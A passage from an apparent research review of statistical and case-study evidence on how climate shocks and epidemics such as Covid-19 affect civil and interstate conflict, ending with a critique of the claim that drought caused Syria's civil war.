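So for climate as a whole, the two sides had nearly the same average for civil conflict, about 4%, and Hsiang and colleagues were right that it differed from zero. But the wide range is the more useful figure for someone who wants to know what a hot year will do in one particular country, especially one that nobody has studied. (Burke and Buhaug later sat on the same panel of experts, which agreed in 2019 that climate had influenced some conflicts but less than other causes had.)

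### Smaller effects in the newer studies

When Burke, Hsiang and Miguel updated their meta-analysis in 2015, with 55 studies, the estimate for temperature hardly changed, at 11.3% more group conflict per standard deviation (σ). In the next update, *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (2024), Burke, Ferguson and colleagues drew on 80 studies and found smaller average effects, though still statistically significant. In slides for a World Bank seminar, they put the median effect at about 5% more group conflict per σ of temperature, roughly half the earlier figure. For crimes such as assault and homicide, it was about 2%.

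| Analysis | What it covered | Increase in conflict per σ |
|---|---|---|
| Hsiang and colleagues, 2013 | 21 studies of modern group conflict | 11.1% for temperature or rainfall, 13.2% for temperature |
| Buhaug and colleagues, 2014 | Civil conflict, previous year's climate | 3.5% for all climate variables |
| Hsiang and colleagues, 2014 | The same selection, current and previous year | 4.1% for all climate variables, 11.2% for temperature |
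| Update of 2015 | 55 studies of all kinds of conflict | 11.3% for temperature (group conflict) |
| Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024 | 47 studies of group conflict | About 5% for temperature (median) |

A 5% increase is modest for any one place. If a country has a 20% chance of conflict in a normal year, a year hotter by 1σ raises it to 21%. The increase matters more when added up over many countries and years. In *Climate change and conflict*, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel estimate that the warming expected by 2050 would increase group conflict by 4.9% to 9.8%. The higher figure is exactly twice the lower, which suggests that the range reflects different amounts of warming and leaves out uncertainty about the effect itself.

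Estimates also depend on the size of the places and the length of the periods that researchers compare. Suppose a drought drives herders out of one district, and they clash with farmers in the next. A study of districts will record the drought and the conflict in different places, while a study of whole countries will record them in the same place. Monthly data raise a similar problem, since heat might bring forward to June a battle that would otherwise have happened in August. Burke, Ferguson and colleagues report that longer periods, and more years of follow-up after each shock, tend to give larger effects, whereas the effect would shrink over longer periods if such shifts in timing were the main explanation.

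They also tested whether income changes the effect of heat on conflict, using data from 1989 to 2019 for a grid of African squares, each one degree of latitude by one of longitude. The effect was much smaller in countries with higher incomes. This counts against applying the African estimates to the United States, China or Russia, which are far richer than most countries in the sample.

### A projection for Africa

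If poverty makes a country more sensitive to heat, and heat and war both make it poorer, the effects may compound. In the working paper *Climate Change, Conflict, and the Risk of Economic Collapse in Africa*, Ferguson, Burke and colleagues (2025) estimate the size of this combined effect using past data on temperature, growth and conflict and a large set of climate models. Under a high-emissions scenario (RCP 7.0), they project that the incidence of conflict in Africa may rise by 5.1 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 13.0), and the share of countries whose economies shrink over the century as a whole by 12.2 points (interval 2.0 to 27.5).

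These are percentage points, so the increase is much larger than the 5% in the meta-analysis. If conflict affects 20% of countries, a relative increase of 5% would raise that to 21%, while an increase of 5.1 percentage points would raise it to about 25%.

About 82% of the extra conflict, or a little over four of the five points, comes from conflict and economic growth affecting each other. Heat lowers output and provokes some fighting, which damages the economy further. Lower incomes then make rebels cheaper to recruit and reduce government revenue, which leads to more fighting and even lower incomes.

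A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can multiply a small effect. Suppose warming directly adds one percentage point to the risk of conflict, each point of conflict reduces income by 2%, and each 1% of lost income adds 0.4 points of conflict. The first point lowers income by 2%, which adds another 0.8 points. Those lower income by 1.6%, which adds 0.64 points, and so on. The total increase is five points, four of them from feedback. If each 1% of lost income adds 0.3 points instead, the total is only 2.5. If it adds 0.5, every round adds another full point and the total keeps growing. Ferguson and colleagues call the bad outcome a poverty trap, in which conflict prevents the growth that would have reduced conflict, and they see evidence that one is emerging in parts of Africa.

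Such a projection is fragile because, as the example shows, slightly weaker links halve the total. Researchers know the strength of these links only roughly, so the interval runs from almost nothing to 13 points. The feedback affects growth less than conflict, accounting for only about 14% of the projected GDP losses. The projection covers conflict and poverty in African countries, not great-power war.

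### Weather, climate change and adaptation

*The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk* observes that most of the research concerns short-term variations in temperature and rainfall. The effect of lasting warming could be smaller or larger. It could be smaller because, as Chassang and Padró i Miquel argue, a permanent loss of income gives people less reason to rebel than a temporary one. It could be larger because a family can survive one failed harvest on its savings, but not five in a row.

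The main reply to this objection is the finding that effects are larger over longer periods. Burke, Ferguson and colleagues infer from this that societies may not adapt automatically, even over a decade. This evidence is helpful, but weather is less plausibly random over longer periods. Over decades, temperature and conflict may both follow trends for unrelated reasons, which was Buhaug's objection to the 2009 study. Attributing a past war to climate change also requires calculating how much warming raised the odds of the weather in question, as climate scientists did for the drought before Syria's civil war.

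There is good evidence that societies can weaken the link between weather and violence. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel describe several studies that compare places before and after a change that protected incomes:

- After India guaranteed paid work to rural households, poor monsoons had less effect on the Maoist insurgency known as the Naxalite rebellion.
- In Indonesia, a lack of rain had much less effect on violence where farmers had irrigation.
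- In China between 1470 and 1900, droughts became less likely to cause peasant revolts where farmers had adopted the sweet potato, which tolerates dry weather.

In each case the weather stayed as variable as before but did less damage to incomes or harvests and had less effect on violence. That supports the economic explanations of climate-related conflict over the theory that heat simply makes people aggressive. Aggression may still play some part. In a laboratory in Nairobi, people from politically marginalised ethnic groups destroyed more of other players' winnings in a game when the room was hot.

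Adaptation does not always last. Cash payments to poor families in Mexico weakened the effect of heat on homicide, but the effect returned to its original level within five years. Poor countries also cannot count on becoming rich enough to adapt, because warming may slow their growth. The paper's projections for 2050 leave out new forms of adaptation, so they show what would happen if societies responded to heat as they have in the past.

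### Violent places and missing results

In 2018 Courtland Adams and colleagues reviewed the literature on climate and conflict for *Nature Climate Change* and found that researchers disproportionately study places where there is already fighting. They focus much less on the countries most exposed to climate change. Such studies can show how climate affects conflict in violent places, but applying their results to more peaceful ones would probably overestimate the risk of conflict there.

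This objection is weaker against within-place studies than against case studies. A regression that compares violent years in Sudan with peaceful ones isn't biased merely because Sudan has had many wars, and grids that cover a whole continent include thousands of peaceful squares. Applying the average from such a sample to the whole world is harder to justify. The studies rely heavily on Africa, and the country data show little effect elsewhere, so a global figure of 5% per σ may be too high for most countries.

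Researchers may also fail to publish, or fail to collect, results that show no effect. Buhaug and colleagues argued that the 2013 meta-analysis had this problem. They wrote that it used a single 2004 study for the link between national rainfall and civil war, although several later studies had reached different conclusions, and that it took only one climate variable from each study, often the one with the strongest effect.

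Hsiang and colleagues replied that they had used the main result of each study and left out exact replications to avoid counting the same data twice. To estimate how many results they would have had to miss to change their conclusion, they added copies of the most negative study in their sample, by Theisen, Holtermann and Buhaug, to the analysis. The average was almost unchanged at 10.4% with five copies, fell to 8.2% with twenty, and became statistically indistinguishable from zero only with more than 80. Selective omission on that scale is hard to believe, but the test shows only that some effect exists. A much smaller amount of selection could still have exaggerated its size.

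Small samples make exaggeration likely. Let p be the share of observations with a conflict and N the number of observations. By a standard approximation, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least:

smallest detectable relative effect per σ = 2.8 × √((1 − p) / (p × N))

With 40 countries, 22 years and war in 11% of country-years, this comes to about 27%. The approximation ignores fixed effects and the fact that wars last several years. If the true effect is 5%, most studies of that size will miss it, and the few that find a statistically significant effect will overestimate it several times over. If journals prefer significant results, the published average will be too high. The estimate halved between 2015 and 2024 as the number of studies grew, which is consistent with this bias, but the drop could also have come from the newer studies covering different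 places at different scales.

### Conflict between states

Almost all of this evidence is about violence within countries. The 47 studies of group conflict reviewed by Burke, Ferguson and colleagues cover violence such as civil wars, riots and communal conflict. Wars between states matter more to how climate change could lead to extinction, but the research on them is separate and much smaller.

The studies that exist suggest some connection between climate and armed conflict. *Climate-related migration and population health* cites work in which states had a higher risk of interstate conflict if they had less rainfall, more variable rainfall, more extreme weather or more foreign immigrants. The immigration result is consistent with the study of drought-driven migration that Vanden Eynde and Vargas describe.

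Colleen Devlin and Cullen Hendrix published one of the more careful studies of rainfall in 2014. They studied militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, often without killing anyone. Pairs of states with more variable rainfall had more of these disputes, but pairs had fewer when both states had a dry year at the same time. The finding about variability is weaker evidence of cause and effect because long-run variability hardly changes for any given pair. Devlin and Hendrix therefore had to compare different pairs, which may differ in many ways besides rainfall, as Sudan and Portugal do. The fall in disputes during shared dry years is more convincing because those years come and go at random. It also fits Posen's argument that a shock which weakens both sides makes them less willing to fight.

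Research on shared rivers has mostly found cooperation. Aaron Wolf, Shira Yoffe and Mark Giordano compiled about 1,800 dealings between states over water from 1948 to 1999, and classed roughly two-thirds of them as cooperative. Only 37 involved violence, 30 of them between Israel and its neighbours. Most of the dealings may have taken place when there was enough water, so these counts do not show how states behave when a river runs low. Jaroslav Tir and Douglas Stinnett (2012) found that water scarcity raised the risk of military conflict between states that share a river, but that treaties with strong institutions could offset this increase.

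More research will not easily close the gap, because wars between states are rare. Suppose a pair of neighbouring states has a one in 200 chance of an armed conflict in any year, and a hotter year raises that chance by 5% per σ, as it seems to for conflict within countries. About 300 pairs of countries share a land border. By the same approximation as before, researchers would need around 2,000 years of records to detect the effect reliably. With the eighty years since the Second World War, they could expect to detect only an effect of about 25% per σ or more. A study that finds no effect would therefore not rule out a substantial effect of climate on interstate war. Wars between great powers are far too few to run the regression at all.

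## Statistical studies of epidemics and armed conflict

Most of the statistical evidence on how large epidemics affect war comes from the first year of Covid-19. Such epidemics are much rarer than the hotter and cooler years that every country has, which give climate researchers thousands of natural experiments.

Researchers could study that year almost as it happened because two projects kept daily records. The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) uses news and humanitarian reports to log battles, bombings, attacks on civilians, riots and protests. The Oxford Covid-19 Government Response Tracker logs closures, travel bans and stay-at-home orders. ACLED includes events in which nobody dies, so its counts cannot be compared with counts of conflicts that pass the threshold of 25 deaths a year.

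### Counting battles before and after

A simple comparison suggests that the pandemic reduced violent conflict somewhat. Salemi (2020) reports in *Does covid-19 raise the risk of violent conflict?* that there was 23% less violent conflict from March to August 2020 than in the same months of 2019, with 20% fewer battles and 40% fewer bombings and other remote attacks.

She doubts that Covid-19 was the reason. On 5 March, six days before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic, Russia and Turkey agreed a ceasefire in Idlib, the Syrian province with most of the remaining fighting. Syria accounted for a quarter of the bombings and remote attacks that ACLED recorded in 2020 (Bloem and Salemi 2020, *COVID-19 and Conflict*), so a truce in one province could lower the world total. In *A Great and Sudden Change*, Pavlik (2020) found that political violence fell by 10% over the first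 16 weeks of the pandemic. Pavlik also traced most of the fall to Syria and Afghanistan, where the causes were mostly unrelated to the virus. Over the same weeks, attacks on civilians by state forces rose by 30%.

### Comparing countries by when the virus arrived

The virus reached different countries in different weeks, which allows a better comparison. In an invented example, a country has 20 battles a week before its lockdown and 22 afterwards, while fighting falls by 10% in countries that have not yet locked down. Without the lockdown, the country would probably have had 18 battles a week, so the estimated effect is four extra battles a week. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that fighting in the two groups of countries would have changed in the same way without the lockdowns.

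Mehrl and Thurner (2021), in *The Effect of the Covid-19 Pandemic on Global Armed Conflict*, applied it to weekly battle counts from January 2018 to the end of April 2020, leaving out the Americas. Their model has the form:

expected battles in country i in week w = exp(α(i,y) + γ(w) + βT(i,w))

T is 0 until the country reports its first case and 1 from then on. In a second version, T switches to 1 when the government orders people to stay at home. α is a fixed effect for each country in each calendar year y, γ is a fixed effect for each week, and β measures the effect of the virus or the lockdown.

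Averaged over all the countries, neither the first case nor the lockdown had a detectable effect on the number of battles. The 95% interval for the change in weekly battles per country ran from 2.9 fewer to 1.9 more after a first case, and from 3.0 fewer to 7.2 more after a lockdown. But battles became less common in Southeast Asia, Europe and the Caucasus after the first cases, and lockdowns in the Middle East seemed to add about 20 battles a week per country.

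The Middle Eastern figure may partly reflect violence in Libya, which Mehrl and Thurner give as an example of renewed fighting. Salemi found that violence there rose steadily in the first half of 2020 and that the trend did not change in March, when Libya began to respond to the virus. A fixed effect for the whole of 2020 does not control for a rise within that year, so the weeks after a lockdown would appear more violent than the weeks before it even if the lockdown had no effect.

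### The nine-point fall that disappeared

An early paper appeared to show that lockdowns suppress conflict. In *Shutdown policies and worldwide conflict*, Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2020) compared countries by the timing of their national shutdowns and estimated that a shutdown cut the probability of conflict on a given day by about 9 percentage points. A country that had conflict events on 50% of days before its shutdown would have them on about 41% of days afterwards. The researchers attributed the change to fewer battles, protests and attacks on civilians.

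The revised version of their paper, *Shutdown policies and conflict worldwide* (Berman, Couttenier and colleagues, 2021), no longer supports this. They used data on 134 countries up to 1 September 2020 and analysed demonstrations separately from violence by organised armed groups. They scored each country from 0 to 1 on how strictly it applied eight kinds of restriction, and counted it as shut down once its average score reached 0.6, which happened in 112 countries. They estimated the effect for each day from 120 days before the shutdown to 120 days after it. The estimates for the days before are a check on the method, because a difference between the groups of countries at that stage could not be an effect of the shutdown.

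Demonstrations fell by 0.8 a day in the first month, from an average of 1.5, but returned to their old level in the second. Armed violence rose slightly, and the increase was statistically significant by the fourth month. The rise was greatest in countries that were poor, authoritarian or ethnically polarised. The journal version, published by Berman and colleagues in 2022 under the same title, reports the same pattern. Because only protest fell, and only briefly, the nine-point figure is not evidence that lockdowns reduce war.

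### Closer studies of particular conflicts

Lockdowns may still have hindered some armed groups. *Locking Down Violence* (Brancati, Birnir and Idlbi, 2023) examines attacks by the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq, Syria and Egypt. Its data run from the end of 2018 to June 2020, according to the University of Maryland. Governments usually impose curfews where they expect violence, so curfews can appear to cause it. Brancati and colleagues think this explains why an earlier study in Israel linked curfews to more suicide attacks. In 2020, by contrast, the three governments locked down every district, whether or not it had insurgents.

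Curfews reduced ISIS attacks, especially in populated areas, and travel bans reduced them outside the group's bases. Interviews with officials, officers and local people suggested that fighters had lost the crowds they hid in and attacked, while their finances were largely unaffected. If so, the effect should last only as long as the restrictions.

Salemi, by contrast, found that violence in Iraq was increasing and that ISIS was responsible for much of the increase. The two findings could both be true, because American and Iraqi forces cut back their operations at the start of the pandemic, which would have helped ISIS while curfews hindered it. A study of curfews measures only the effect of the curfews, not the net effect of an epidemic on a war.

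Ide (2021), in *COVID-19 and armed conflict*, studied the first six months of 2020 in nine countries that were already at war. Fighting declined in Afghanistan, Colombia, Thailand and Yemen, mostly because governments or rebels found it hard to move and supply their forces, or wanted to win public support. It increased in India, Iraq, Libya, Pakistan and the Philippines, where armed groups or governments took advantage of the fact that their opponents were weaker or that the world was paying less attention. Ide found little sign that the disease had brought enemies together, and hardship had not yet become a cause of fighting.

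Nine countries are too few to show which outcome is more typical, and the count depends on the dates covered. In a May 2020 version, Ide had found three declines instead of four. The declines also had a drawback, since the Taliban and Colombia's ELN rebels used the lull to recruit people the crisis had made poorer, according to the University of Melbourne's *Coronavirus escalated armed conflicts in several war-torn countries*.

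### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from bad data on the disease. International Crisis Group's *The World’s Conflicts Didn’t Take a Pandemic Break* (2023) says that Yemen had reported only about 12,000 cases of Covid-19 by March 2023, and considers this a significant underestimate. In a study that relied on case counts, Yemen would appear barely affected by the pandemic. Mehrl and Thurner needed only the date of the first reported case, but that date is also wrong if a country at war is slow to start testing.

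Data on the fighting were also less reliable than usual, because journalists stayed at home, editors had other news to cover, and governments found it easier to suppress reports of repression. Underreporting makes violence seem to fall, so Mehrl and Thurner trust their estimated increase in the Middle East more than their estimated declines elsewhere. Berman and colleagues allowed for differences in press freedom, but this barely changed their estimate for demonstrations. They also dropped the last ten days of their data, because ACLED often adds events late, which makes the most recent weeks look too peaceful.

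A more basic problem is that the pandemic affected the whole world at once. If the global recession increased fighting by 10% in every country, the fixed effects for each week in Mehrl and Thurner's model would absorb the increase, and the model would show no effect from the pandemic. The method can measure what happens when the virus or a lockdown reaches one country before another, but not the effects of falling world trade or of major powers turning their attention to problems at home. Those last two effects matter most for the argument that a pandemic could lead to a great-power war.

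Lockdowns also began at nearly the same time. No country in Berman and colleagues' sample had shut down before early March, but about half had done so within a month. That left only a few weeks to compare many locked-down countries with many that were still open. The 22 countries that never passed the threshold may have differed from the rest in other ways. For reasons like these, Bloem and Salemi doubted that such designs could isolate the effect of a lockdown, and instead described trends in five countries.

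Mehrl and Thurner's data end seven weeks after the WHO declared a pandemic. That is long enough to see whether curfews prevent ambushes, but too short for lost wages to increase rebel recruitment or for lost tax revenue to weaken governments. Berman and colleagues' longer study found a slow rise in violence, as one would expect if the economic effects came later, although other explanations are possible.

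Mehrl and Thurner's estimates are also imprecise. The average country in Berman and colleagues' sample had about 15 violent events a week, and only some of these were battles. An extra 1.9 battles, the upper end of Mehrl and Thurner's interval for the effect of a first case, would therefore be an increase in battles of roughly 13% or more. Their study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one recent studies find for heat, about 5% per standard deviation.

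### After the first months

Later data show more violence, but it is hard to say how much of it the pandemic caused. *A Year of COVID-19* (Kishi, 2021) reports that ACLED recorded fewer conflict events worldwide in 2020 than in 2019, but that political violence rose in more countries than it fell in. Both can be true because a few very violent countries account for much of the total.

Political violence in Africa rose by 4,328 events, according to a Brookings summary of the ACLED figures. *One Year After* (2021), a working paper from the German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA), found that sub-Saharan Africa had 60% more violent events and 40% more deaths in 2020 than before the pandemic. Covid-19 was a statistically significant factor in many of the paper's models, but few of these results were robust. Conflict was already increasing before 2020, as CSIS's *Beyond Emergency Pandemic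 Response* points out, so some of the rise would probably have happened without the pandemic.

The best evidence of an economic effect concerns food. *Conflicts increased in Africa shortly after COVID-19 lockdowns* (2022) covers 24 African countries from 2015 to 2020. According to an Economics Observatory summary of an earlier version, the probability of violence against civilians rose by 0.7 percentage points when local prices rose by 10%. Each additional government anti-poverty measure introduced in response to COVID-19 reduced the probability of such violence, and of riots and food-related conflicts, by about 0.2 percentage points. Fighting can raise prices by closing roads and markets, so the 0.7-point figure may partly reflect the effect of violence on prices. The result for anti-poverty measures resembles the finding that guaranteed work in India weakened the link between poor monsoons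 and insurgency.

Even the studies published in 2022 and 2023 mostly use data that end in 2020. Looking back over three years, International Crisis Group concluded that research had found little correlation between the spread of Covid-19 and patterns of conflict. It suggested that the disease did not kill or disable enough people to stop armies and rebel groups from fighting. Yemen recorded more than 200,000 cases of cholera in 2020, so for its people Covid-19 was one disease among several. A pandemic that killed a large share of young adults could affect wars very differently, in ways the Covid-19 studies cannot show.

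### The global ceasefire

On 23 March 2020 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a ceasefire in every war so that health workers could fight COVID-19. By June at least 171 states had declared their support. The appeal was close to a direct test of the idea that a shared danger brings enemies together. Wise, Badanjak and colleagues tracked the results for a year in *Pandemic Pauses* (2021).

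Researchers counted 25 ceasefires in 17 countries by March 2021. Only 12 mentioned Covid-19, and some of the others would very likely have happened without the pandemic. The Taliban and the Afghan government stopped fighting for the Eid holidays, as they had in 2018, and a July 2020 truce in Ukraine followed a long series of similar agreements. Two of the 25 were truces in a war between Armenia and Azerbaijan that began during the pandemic.

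Only six of the 25 ceasefires were agreements between opposing sides. The other 19 were unilateral declarations, often conditional on the enemy not attacking. Armed groups had reasons to declare ceasefires that had little to do with health, such as gaining recognition abroad or a pause when they were losing. When a declaration set a time limit, it was usually 14 to 30 days. Colombia's ELN announced a one-month ceasefire. In the Philippines, the communist New People's Army resumed fighting after 26 days. In Yemen, the Saudi-led coalition declared a two-week ceasefire, which its Houthi opponents rejected.

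Most of the groups that had welcomed the call were fighting again within months, according to International Crisis Group. In another GIGA working paper, Bank, Deepen and colleagues found no meaningful short-term fall in violence in many long-running conflicts. The UN Security Council did not endorse the ceasefire until 1 July because China and the United States spent months arguing over whether the resolution should mention the WHO.

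Wise and colleagues could not tell whether 2020 had more ceasefires than usual, because nobody had counted informal and unilateral ones in earlier years. The UN's appeal for a global ceasefire may have produced some extra pauses, and even a few weeks without fighting can help a clinic a great deal. But there is little sign that the appeal led to lasting settlements.

### Ebola, malaria and other diseases

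Ebola kills a much larger share of the people it infects than Covid-19 does. The West African epidemic of 2014–16 infected more than 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Some of the violence it provoked came from fear and distrust of the authorities. In September 2014, villagers in Womey, Guinea, killed eight members of a delegation that had come to teach people about the disease. The economists Ada González-Torres and Elena Esposito compared places with different levels of infection and found that the epidemic increased civil violence. But Liberia and Sierra Leone, whose civil wars had ended only about a decade earlier, did not return to war.

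In a 2017 paper, *Pathogens, Weather Shocks and Civil Conflicts*, Matteo Cervellati, Uwe Sunde and Simona Valmori looked for a more general effect by comparing countries' exposure to diseases spread by insects and other carriers. Climate largely determines where these diseases are endemic, so war is unlikely to explain the differences in exposure. They found that weather shocks favourable to outbreaks raised the risk of civil conflict where exposure was high. Berman and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that infectious disease can cause civil conflict. However, weather that helps mosquitoes breed can also damage crops, which makes it hard to separate the effects of disease and hunger.

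Cervellati, Sunde and Esposito later studied malaria in Africa month by month, on a grid like those used in climate research. Civil violence increased as soon as conditions suited an outbreak, mainly in places where people had little immunity. This is better evidence than a comparison of whole countries, because the timing is precise and immunity should make no difference if the weather affected violence only through harvests. However, malaria returns every year and people who live with it are used to it, so a new disease that spreads worldwide may have different effects.

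### Wars between states

Nearly all of these studies concern violence within states: rebels fighting governments, soldiers attacking civilians, and crowds rioting over food or lockdowns. They do not test Posen's argument that a pandemic makes major powers too pessimistic to fight one another. Pavlik reports that clashes between Indian and Pakistani forces increased in the first months of the pandemic, and Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war in autumn 2020. But two cases cannot show whether the pandemic made such fighting more common.

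No great-power war broke out during the Covid-19 pandemic. None had broken out in the decades before it either, so this is almost no evidence of whether the pandemic made one more or less likely. Any evidence of a change in risk would have to come from how the major powers dealt with each other short of war.

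## Case studies of Syria, the Indus river and Covid-19 diplomacy

A regression can show that fighting became more common after droughts without showing why, and wars between states are too rare for regressions to reveal much. A case study follows one sequence of events closely and can establish when people left their farms, who joined the first protests and what reasons a government gave for its decisions. Such details can rule out an explanation that fits the averages, for example by showing that the migrants thought to have started a city's protests arrived only after the protests had begun.

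A case study cannot show how often the same shock occurred without leading to conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that civil war follows five of 100 severe droughts and also five of 100 comparable periods with normal rain. Drought then makes no difference to the risk of war. But a researcher who studies one of the five wars that followed a drought will probably meet farmers who blame the drought for it. Researchers usually choose a case because a war happened, so they also need to study places that had the same shock but stayed at peace.

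Leaders' stated reasons are imperfect evidence too, because leaders choose them for an audience. According to research summarised in *The Syrian Climate-Migration-Conflict Nexus* (Angermayr, Anthony and colleagues, 2023), the Syrian government at first played down its drought, then later blamed it on climate change, presenting it as the world's problem rather than a failure of Syrian policy.

### The claimed path from drought to war in Syria

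The best-known account of climate change causing a war comes from Kelley, Mohtadi and colleagues (2015), in *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent*. The Fertile Crescent is the farming region that stretches from the eastern Mediterranean through Syria and Iraq. According to their account:

1. Greenhouse gas emissions had been drying the region for decades, which made a severe three-year drought two to three times as likely.
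2. The drought of 2007–10 ruined harvests in Syria's northeast.
3. As many as 1.5 million people left for the outskirts of the cities, which had already taken in large numbers of refugees from Iraq.
4. Overcrowding, unemployment and a corrupt government's neglect of these districts contributed to the uprising of 2011, which became a civil war.

Most of their analysis concerns the first step. Angermayr and colleagues note that Kelley's team did not claim to have shown statistically that climate change caused the conflict. Barack Obama and Prince Charles were less careful, and both linked the drought to the war.

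In *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited*, Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017) checked each step of the argument that drought contributed to the war. Because nobody can prove that drought played no part, they asked whether the published evidence showed that it did, and concluded that the evidence did not show this.

### Was the drought due to climate change?

Selby and colleagues agree that the northeast had an extreme drought. In the winter of 2007/08, Qamishli got a quarter of its usual rain and Deir ez-Zor got 12%. But the winters before and after were no drier than many others in the previous 60 years, and by 2009/10 the rain was back to about normal. Over the three dry years, most of western Syria, including Aleppo, Damascus and Homs, had more rain than usual. Dara'a, the southern town where the uprising took hold, had close to its average, although earlier writers had described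 it as especially hard hit.

Selby and colleagues also dispute the long-term drying trend, and think the record shows one unusually dry decade and no steady decline. Kelley and colleagues used 25 weather stations across a region that includes parts of 14 countries besides Syria. Only five showed a statistically significant decline, even by a lenient standard, and only one of those was in Syria. For the region as a whole, the trend was weak until 1998.

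This objection is only partly convincing. An average over many stations can reveal a decline too small to detect at most of them. Ending the record in 1998 also leaves out the years when human influence on the climate was strongest. But a dry decade at the end of a record can produce a downward linear trend by chance, and the climate models that Kelley and colleagues used to check the trend had errors of up to 40% for this region. Whether climate change made the drought worse therefore remains uncertain.

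### How many people moved, and why?

The figure of 1.5 million migrants comes from a short news report that quoted one Syrian official. Selby and colleagues suspect that he meant the number of people the drought affected, which the UN put at 1.3 million. The UN's most widely used estimate of migration was 40,000 to 60,000 families, or very roughly 200,000 to 500,000 people. Some of them would have moved anyway, since about 135,000 people a year were leaving the countryside for the cities before the drought. Selby and colleagues roughly calculate that the extra migrants made up between 4% and 12% of Syria's urban growth from 2003 to 2010, whereas Kelley and colleagues had implied about half.

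People also had reasons other than drought to leave. In May 2008 the Syrian government abolished fuel subsidies, and fuel prices rose by 342% overnight. A year later it abolished fertiliser subsidies, and fertiliser prices rose by 200% to 450%. Late frost also damaged the 2008 wheat crop. Most wheat in Hasakah, the northeastern province that lost the most people, grew on irrigated land, so Selby and colleagues argue that expensive diesel for the pumps did more damage than the lack of rain. But the two effects are hard to separate, because expensive diesel hurts farmers most in dry years, when they have to pump more water. The combined loss may therefore be larger than the sum of the losses each would have caused alone.

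Later satellite studies weakened the claim that farming collapsed. Eklund, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Societal drought vulnerability and the Syrian climate-conflict nexus*, found that croplands recovered quickly after 2009. Von der Kammer, Dinc and Eklund (2025), in *The Drought-Migration-Conflict Nexus*, combined satellite images and weather records with interviews of Syrian farmers in Turkey, and concluded that rural decline had begun before the drought. UNU-INWEH, the UN University's water institute, reported in its summary of the same work, *UN University Report Challenges Climate Change as Sole Trigger* (2025), that by 2010 farmers were cultivating about 90% of farmable land.

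Satellite images can show that a field is green but not who is farming it. The institute itself reports that state-supported irrigation continued in some areas while small farmers in the northeast lost their subsidies. A family that had sold its sheep and moved to Damascus would have gained nothing from a neighbour's good harvest in 2010. Still, a quick recovery is hard to reconcile with the claim that drought alone had destroyed the rural economy.

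### Did the migrants take part in the uprising?

The first protest of 2011 took place in central Damascus on 17 February, after a policeman assaulted a shopkeeper's son. Mass protests began in Dara'a in mid-March, and security forces responded with lethal violence, which brought out more protesters. That month, local leaders in Dara'a gave the president's envoy a list of 13 demands. These included the governor's dismissal, more political freedom, an end to new restrictions on land sales and cheaper fuel, but none mentioned drought or migrants.

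One of Selby's co-authors, Christiane Fröhlich, interviewed Syrian refugees in Jordan in 2014 and 2015. She heard in only one of 32 interviews that migrants from the northeast had been involved in the early unrest. Other interviewees said that the migrants kept to themselves and went home when the trouble started. The interviews are useful because they directly address the weakest step of the original account, but the sample is small and may be unrepresentative. The interviewees had farmed around Dara'a and in five other areas, but not in Hasakah, and migrants who returned to the northeast when the protests began would have been unlikely to end up in a Jordanian camp.

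The main evidence that migration from drought areas contributed to Syria's unrest comes from satellite images of lights at night. *Climatic Stress, Internal Migration, and Syrian Civil War Onset* (Ash and Obradovich, 2020) used each area's brightness as a stand-in for its population. Areas under severe climatic stress grew dimmer during the drought. Sunni Arab areas that grew brighter between 2005 and 2010 were more likely to have protests, and protests were more common where the drought had been mild. This is what one would expect if migrants left the dry areas and added to grievances where they settled.

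We would also expect roughly the same result if the drought had nothing to do with the protests. Areas can grow brighter because of Iraqi refugees, ordinary urban growth or new power lines, and unrest may have been more likely in growing towns. Ash and Obradovich's results leave the migration explanation plausible, but the link between migrants and the uprising is still the least well supported part of the account.

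The same drought also hit Syria's neighbours. Over the two worst winters, rainfall dropped more in northern Iraq than in Syria, and southeastern Turkey was also dry. Angermayr and colleagues describe a comparison by Eran Feitelson and Amit Tubi, who found that Israel, Jordan and the Palestinian territories suffered only limited damage, with no large migration and no resulting conflict. Feitelson and Tubi conclude that drought can lead to conflict where a society has lost its ability to adapt. The comparison cannot show that Syria would have stayed at peace with normal rain. Syrians were watching the uprisings in Tunisia, Egypt and Libya on television in the winter of 2010–11, and those countries had not had such a drought.

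Most of this criticism does not apply to a possible climate link through world wheat prices. Droughts in Russia and China may have raised those prices before the Arab uprisings, which would have affected bread prices even in countries where the harvest was normal. Selby and colleagues set this idea aside without testing it.

### How much risk did climate change add?

It is possible to estimate the size of the effect without tracing each step. Hsiang and Burke (2025), in *Attributing excess conflict risk in Syria to anthropogenic climate change*, ask how much extra risk someone in the year 2000 should have assigned to Syria, had they known that the drought was coming and how drought affects conflict on average elsewhere. Their formula is:

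P / P₀ ≈ 1 + βD₀ + βD′

P₀ is the probability of conflict in Syria without the drought, given its politics, history and all other factors. P is the probability with the drought. D₀ is the part of the drought that would have happened without human-caused climate change, and D′ is the part that climate change added, both measured in standard deviations (σ). β is the relative increase in conflict for each σ of drought.

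According to Kelley and colleagues' data, winter rainfall in 2007–10 averaged 2.48σ below normal, and climate change accounted for 1.08σ of that. The other 1.40σ was natural. For β, Hsiang and Burke use 3.54% per σ, the average for persistent rain shortages in the meta-analysis that they and Edward Miguel updated in 2015. The results are:

- natural part of the drought: 1.40 × 3.54% = about 5% more risk
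- human-caused part: 1.08 × 3.54% = about 3.8% more risk

The 90% interval for the human-caused part runs from 1.1% to 7.3%, because both the 1.08 and the 3.54 are uncertain. (The abstract gives a central figure of 3.6%.)

These are relative increases. If 1,000 countries just like Syria each had a 10% chance of civil war with normal rain, about 100 would have a war. The number would rise to 105 with the natural drought alone, and to 109 with the drought made worse by climate change. Climate change would be responsible for about four of the 109 wars, but nobody could say which four. Hsiang and Burke therefore reject the idea that climate change accounts for most of Syria's risk.

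The note appeared in 2025 but uses a value for β from 2015. The 2024 update of the meta-analysis roughly halved the estimated effect of temperature. If the effect of rainfall fell by the same proportion, β would be 1.77% and climate change would have added only 1.9% to Syria's risk.

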